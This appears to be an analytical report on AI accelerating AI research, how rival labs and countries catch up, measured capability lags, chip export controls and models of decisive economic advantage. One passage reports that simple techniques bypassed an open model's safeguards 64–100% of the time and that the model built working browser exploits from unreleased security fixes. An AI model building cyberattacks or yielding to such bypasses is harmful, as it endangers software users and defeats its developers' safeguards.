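Anthropic has published more than its competitors about AI speeding up AI research. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. A Chinese news report on the essay, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In an internal survey, staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Code is easy to count but is a poor measure of research, and the gain staff estimated was only half as large as the increase in code.

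In September the company tried to measure research more directly, using a method described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 types, and had Claude judge AI's share of the work in each. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Having a model grade its own contribution is an obvious weakness, but only a very large, new bias could explain a rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

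The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei called this recursive self-improvement, said it was starting to happen across the industry, and gave it as a reason to slow down. In June, Anthropic had used the same phrase more strictly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and said that nobody had achieved this. The two statements are compatible, because AI can speed up research well before it can do the research without people.

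A small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

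Readers can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the estimate of a doubled pace is correct, it would cut a doubling time of one year to six months. A six-month lead would then amount to a factor of 2 instead of 1.4, or between 1.5 and 2.7 across METR's range.

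Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger increase in individual researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold increase.

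Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the speed-up to AI. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and once that extra compute is counted, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. If Tadepalli is right, a leader can't widen its lead through better models alone and has to keep adding chips too.

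A more sceptical explanation gives AI systems almost no role in the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best available models began improving about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that laboratories began training models to reason at length. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this earlier speed-up was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's, which came in late 2025, looks much the same. Anthropic may simply have started using the same training method later. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because they were not good enough then. This explanation would account for why the pace of progress at the frontier has not doubled twice. It fits less well with the growth in Claude's share of research during 2026, though that share could rise a good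 deal before it had much effect on the pace. OpenAI also sped up first, but Anthropic later overtook it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers use most of the compute to find the algorithms. In that case, a rival who learned the method could train a similar model with far fewer chips than were needed to discover the method.

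According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish further concluded that progress may keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Outsiders who judge a laboratory's position by the size of its largest run could then miss a widening gap.

### Patel against Erdil

In autumn 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

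Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, so an AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would be very useful to it. Patel also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

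The analogy is weak because checking an answer can take much more computing power in AI research. A computer can check many proofs with little computation, but testing a training method may require a large experiment, and methods that only work at scale require the largest ones. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait for a similar reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he describes the disputed scenario as AI using a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that it makes, say, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated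 in 2027.

These forecasts imply very different leads. If capability would otherwise double every year, ten years of progress in six months would mean ten doublings, and a rival six months behind would face systems about 1,000 times as capable as its own. Without that acceleration, the leader's systems would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, or twice as capable at the pace METR measured. Even Erdil's lower figure therefore leaves a real chance of a very large gap.

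The calculation depends on the six-month head start, though, and OpenAI is also speeding up its research. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most increased their spending on internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. If two laboratories entered the same explosion three weeks apart instead of six months, the gap between them would be about 2.2.

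## How rivals catch up, and how large the leads are now

A laboratory might enter an intelligence explosion three weeks or six months ahead of its nearest rival, depending partly on what the rival can learn from it beforehand. A follower rarely has to repeat all of the leader's work. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its model's answers or steal the model itself. Even a follower that does none of these things knows that the leader's result is possible.

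### Routes to the frontier

Independent discovery is usually the slowest way for rivals to catch up, but the leader can't prevent it. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978. It later emerged that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s, so secrecy had kept Britain ahead for a few years.

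Followers tend to go faster once they have seen a result. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach its score. A rival that has committed to a different approach may take longer. Bostrom thought such a rival could need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

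Rivals can use published research as soon as it appears. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper, so other laboratories could try the method themselves. The leader can slow rivals by not publishing. Followers still need chips to test a published method and adapt it to their own models, but they can skip the failed experiments, which may have used most of the compute that went into developing it.

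Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which ideas failed. California courts rarely enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher there can start at a rival within weeks. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Even government bans on such movement have failed. Britain barred skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorized the design of the latest cotton-spinning machines, left in 1789, and had copies running in Rhode Island within two years. However, a new employee can't bring compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Hiring may also become a less effective way to catch up as AI does more of the research, because, as Bostrom pointed out, an AI system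 has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest between the United States and China, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect answers from American models and use them to reproduce much of the models' ability at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, since it is both a target and a competitor of these laboratories. But it cites a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance, who described distillation as a shortcut that spares laboratories the expense of building their own training data. Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. The copying laboratory also needs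 a fair amount of compute, and it can't distil a model it can't query.

Theft of the weights could be the fastest route. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in a little over two hours. A thief then needs only enough suitable chips to run the model, whereas the Soviet Union, even with Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, still needed reactors and years of work to make the plutonium. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Laboratories can limit how fast data leaves their servers, which gives them more time to notice a theft. A stolen model also becomes outdated as newer ones appear, and a thief who hasn't taken the training methods too may not know how to build the next one.

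Open-weight releases let followers obtain a model without stealing it. They bring everyone up to the level of the released model, and any laboratory can then train it further. The leader can keep its own weights private but cannot control what other companies publish. Those companies may stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private.

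### Lags in past technology races

Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
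| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

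Some of these dates depend on the choice of milestone. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb evidently ends with the Soviet test of a full two-stage weapon in 1955, since the Soviet device of 1953 was a weaker design. The Soviet Union had test-flown an intercontinental missile by 1957, two years before the date used to count the United States as first.

Rivals used to take much longer to catch up. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, with death as the penalty for revealing it, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did. Bostrom concluded that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical of modern strategic projects. He thought surveillance and globalisation might shorten it further, though some gap would remain because one project would always have better staff or luckier ideas.

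Bostrom then compared these lags with the time it might take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together. For transitions of intermediate length, the outcome depends on when progress accelerates. He gave the example of a one-year transition in which the leader is six months ahead. Progress is fairly slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and superintelligence follows three months later. The leader then finishes three months before its rival reaches the point where progress accelerates.

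Six races are a small sample, and all were between two rich states that spent heavily to match each other. Countries with fewer resources took much longer. China, for example, put a person in orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union did. A follower that falls too far behind may also lose the ability to copy the leader. Bostrom compared this to a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the riders ahead. A laboratory several generations behind may not understand the leader's methods or have machines that can run them.

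### Kokotajlo's argument for hoarding

Many people who expect gradual progress conclude that no single project will gain a decisive lead, since no project can out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one AI project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

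Kokotajlo's argument starts from his view that, several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If events run 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage that 30 years gave then, and if they run 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

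A project could get that far ahead by hoarding its innovations. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations is ahead of everyone, even though the others together invent far more. It also invents slightly faster than the next project, so the gap grows.

A project that hoards its technology may still end up sharing it, because staff or spies leak its secrets or because it has to sell the technology to raise money. Kokotajlo didn't expect either pressure to increase 10 to 100 times, even if the pace of research did. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. When he wrote, DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. England had failed to keep its industrial machinery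 secret, but it would have had to do so for decades, and a whole economy leaks more than one company does. Followers could also pool their own secrets, but Kokotajlo argued that a successful coalition would be another project, which might win the decisive lead itself.

In early 2021 he withdrew the central step of his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader holds 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and a 90-idea lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 900 ideas.

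Kokotajlo compared rival AI projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of such rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

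He came to think that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely research is spread. He still thought that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably have enough to gain one. He also thought a decisive lead was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods, because spying would not speed up as much as AI research.

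A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Part of the original argument would then still hold, because the lead in ideas can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks. The condition about concentration is easier to apply to 2026. The leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, as he predicted, but there are at least three, and followers have stayed close.

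### Measured gaps in late 2026

Raschka, who writes about language models, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

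Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the result depends partly on when you measure it.

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts these models' average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equaled eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

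The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on an index built from hacking and security tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

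In this case, some evidence comes from outside the benchmarks. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI then had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, and built a working attack on each version for about $1,000 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It could not do the same to Chrome. Anthropic's partners had meanwhile used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the five-month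 lead was useful even though it did not stop others from gaining the ability.

Zhipu managed this even though its spending on compute was a small fraction of Anthropic's, which suggests that following costs much less than leading.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on 9 November. If eight points equal four months, as the May figures imply, its five-point lead was about eleven weeks.

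The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, but many of them are less powerful. Epoch AI based these estimates on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The records show where a chip was shipped, but not necessarily where it ended up or who is using it.

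### What public scores leave out

Developers can tune their models for public tests, and the questions may turn up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, the gaps on public leaderboards are about four months too small.

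Public scores may also understate the lead because laboratories don't release every model immediately. Raschka allows that laboratories may have reached each score earlier in private. The real lead is the public lag, plus the time the leader holds back its models, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is three months, the leader tests a model for four months before release, and the follower releases its model after one month, the real lead is six months. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would appear to catch up, while its actual lead might be growing.

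Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how far ahead their unreleased models are. But if Chinese companies now keep their best models private too, comparisons based on their open-weight models make China look further behind than it is.

Closed laboratories may find other advantages that are hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. The developer of a downloadable model sees little of this feedback, because much of the model's use happens on other people's machines.

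### Export controls and the 12–24 month claim

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese researchers can still learn from American papers, but they have fewer chips to test the ideas on. Anthropic argues that stricter controls, together with measures against distillation, could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States by 2028.

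A lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible if compute is all that matters. If training runs normally grow fourfold a year, as assumed earlier, a sevenfold advantage in compute, roughly the current American one, gives a lead of about 17 months. An elevenfold advantage, which Anthropic cites as one estimate of what tighter rules would achieve, gives about 21. Measured lags are much shorter, and the routes described above probably explain much of the difference. To get the full 12 to 24 months, the US government would have to close most of those routes, and it cannot stop independent discovery.

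The United States has struggled to keep even chips from reaching China. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers there. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the smuggled Nvidia chips together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

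Chinese companies also had a legal way around the controls. American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Alibaba and ByteDance could train their flagship models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, the Financial Times reported. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at this remote use. Nanos and colleagues see the rule as part of an American escalation and expect more legislation.

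The rule is too new to have affected any benchmark results. Chinese laboratories might release new models less often if it cut them off from the chips they use abroad. A company that launched each model two months behind the frontier and then waited a year would be 14 months behind just before its next launch. A 14-month gap is within Anthropic's range, though another Chinese laboratory might release a model in the meantime.

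Controls may also push China to build what it can't buy. Anthropic argues that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and still can't make the best ones in quantity. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China has so far shown little sign of replacing the missing hardware, but its laboratories have been more successful at getting good results from fewer chips. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute should slow this progress too, because finding better algorithms takes compute. But that applies mainly to discovering new methods, and a follower can often copy existing ones.

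Six months after Anthropic made its claim, public measures show no move towards a 12-month lead. They don't refute the claim, because Anthropic made the lead conditional on enforcement that had barely started. Even a 12-month lead would not be decisive in Bostrom's sense. Anthropic itself rejects the idea of a point after which one side has won for good, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage".

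### A rival that is slightly behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. The case for racing assumes that AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage over competitors without it. An AGI that could overwhelm a country equipped with today's AI might not overwhelm a rival whose own system is nearly as good.

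Kokotajlo rated the Germany of 1939 far above the whole world of 1910, but Germany had to fight its contemporaries. He estimated that by 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, a gap that in chess would give them about a 15% chance of winning. Forecasts of what AGI could do to present-day armies or companies also compare it with the wrong opponents, because by the time AGI exists, those armies and companies will have better AI too.

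The objection that rivals will catch up is weaker when progress is faster. At the pace of 2026, a rival three to seven months behind has a system broadly similar to the leader's. During an intelligence explosion, the same few months could leave the rival's system as far behind as the world of 1910 was behind the Germany of 1939. The objection also depends on the leader waiting while its rivals catch up, and the leader might instead use that time to sabotage their projects.

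## Turning an AI lead into economic dominance

A leader could use its head start to grow richer than its rivals without interfering with them. If two economies start out the same size, and AI lets one grow 30% a year while the other grows 10%, the first will be about 5.3 times as large as the second after ten years (1.3^10 / 1.1^10).

That gap depends on the second economy growing slowly for the whole ten years. If the second economy gets similar AI after six months and then also grows 30% a year, the first stays only 9% larger. A short lead therefore produces economic dominance only if something keeps the follower's growth below the leader's for years.

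### Four gaps between two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 paper by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, models how an AI lead could become economic dominance. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower until nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance. A leader can be far ahead without having this advantage if the gap is not growing.

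The model compares the leader and the follower on the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), their hardware for running it (h) and their ordinary capital, such as factories (k). Each letter stands for the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap, y, is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

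where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, k soon rises to x + z, and so does y. A leader with technology twice as good and twice as much effective labour then earns four times as much as the follower. If investment is slow, it earns only 2.6 times as much at first, and the rest comes as it builds more factories.

Three equations describe how the other gaps change:

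dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a set number of months. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years, as the follower copies the leader. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

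The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns from using its AI (β), but only from as much AI as its hardware can run. Better AI is worth deploying more widely (ρ), a hardware shortage limits deployment (τ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ).

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to how fast capital adjusts and whether hardware limits deployment.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
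|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment can widen each other's gaps, and income follows at once | Income buys hardware, which allows more deployment and better technology |
| Slow capital | The same gaps widen or close, but income responds later | Income, hardware and technology still reinforce one another, with delays |

### When the gaps widen

With plenty of hardware, the gaps close if two conditions hold:

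λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition fails if the leader's technology improves itself fast enough. The second can fail even when the follower is good at copying. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gaps widen because the leader learns from its users faster than the follower learns from the leader. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The gaps can widen slowly, though. With β and ρ at 0.3, a 10% lead in both technology and deployment takes 20 years to become a twofold lead in both.

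When hardware is scarce and capital is fast, the leader can instead pull ahead by reinvesting its income. The gaps widen if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2. If μ is 0.05, roughly equivalent to spending 5% of national income on AI infrastructure, the gaps widen only if β exceeds 0.6. At 10% of national income, the threshold falls to 0.2. A shortage of chips or electricity favours whoever can afford to build more.

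Slow investment gives the follower more time but may not change the outcome. If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is widening, slow investment only delays the gap's effect on income.

### Half the runs end in a hundredfold gap

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow capital, and followed the two economies for 20 years. Sytsma used a hundredfold income gap as a benchmark for extreme dominance. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open that gap from parity in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

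About 51% of the runs reached the benchmark. In another 28%, the model was in the diverging regime but the gap stayed smaller, with the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the other 21%, the economies tended back towards parity. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. With fast capital, the share reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one.

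The 51% figure depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap was self-reinforcing from the outset in about five-eighths of the runs. All of those runs diverged, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82, 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware and two through the development flywheel, which usually ran into a hardware shortage first.

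About 78% of the simulation runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap ended in extreme dominance (a hundredfold gap), against 5% or 6% of those without one. Someone who accepts the simulations' other ranges but gives self-reinforcement only a 10% chance should expect extreme dominance about 13% of the time. Sytsma has shown that economic dominance doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion, but the simulations suggest that dominance on this scale would be unusual without one.

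The top of the range for λx is partly a guess. Sytsma took a value of four from Eth and Davidson's estimate that full automation could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. If only an eighth remained, the top of the range would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

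Sytsma also holds λx constant for the full 20 years, although an intelligence explosion might reach the limits of software within a year or two. Model runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold income gap. A shorter essay by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that the fastest took about three years, while the median for the other runs was 14.5. If the explosion ended before the income gap grew that large, the leader would need to have already turned its better software into something more durable, such as factories and power stations.

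### Acting early or late

For each run that had reached the benchmark, Sytsma also went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich and let the follower respond in one of two ways. Full-stack denial means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to build more capacity. Ecosystem containment means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

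| Response at a fivefold income gap | Avoids a hundredfold gap if technology is self-reinforcing | Avoids it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works much better in the last column because it targets the hardware and income those leaders depend on. Where the technology improves itself, restricting hardware slows the leader but does not affect the source of its growth, and even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

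Sytsma concludes from these results that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The conclusion holds best in the runs where technology is self-reinforcing. In those runs, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early enough, twice as often as when it starts at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, force matters at least as much as timing. Strong denial that starts at a fivefold gap works three times as often as weak denial, and starting it earlier adds little.

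In practice the follower may not have these options. Full-stack denial resembles the American controls on chip exports to China, except that in the model the follower imposes the controls on the leader. China could withhold rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics, but it has no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips.

The model has other limits, most of which Sytsma acknowledges. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of workers never slows the leader down. When Sytsma relaxes this assumption, a decisive advantage remains possible, but deploying more AI raises income less while people still do much of the work. The model also assumes that the AI never escapes its owner's control and that nobody misuses it. It includes only two blocs, which don't form alliances, fight wars or trade goods. Copying also gets no easier for the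 follower as it falls further behind. If it did, Sytsma notes, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a large but finite size.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma treats the follower as a single economy. To dominate every other country, a leader would have to outgrow all of them combined, including any that trade with one another to keep up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a country could do this. He sets aside military force and calls the essay speculative.

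The argument rests on growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Today a country can use its income to build machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could produce both, and the extra workers would raise output and pay for more workers. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. If it did, each economy might follow an equation such as

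Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

in which Y₀ is its starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and that k is 0.001. The first grows 6% a year at first and the second 4%. After 15 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger country's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. The equation can't hold much longer, since it gives the larger country infinite output less than two years later.

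The example assumes that the two countries don't trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and could outgrow it. So a country needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading with the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. At the growth rates in the opening example, a country that began with a quarter would pass half in under seven years. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

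But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would lose access to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson argues that a country large enough to survive without trade could threaten to cut it off, and so obtain terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also reduce its dependence gradually. If its economy were doubling every year, the loss of trade might be worth accepting.

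Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AGI would give the United States plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, and Chinese firms might take the customers instead. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to keep AI from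 authoritarian countries.

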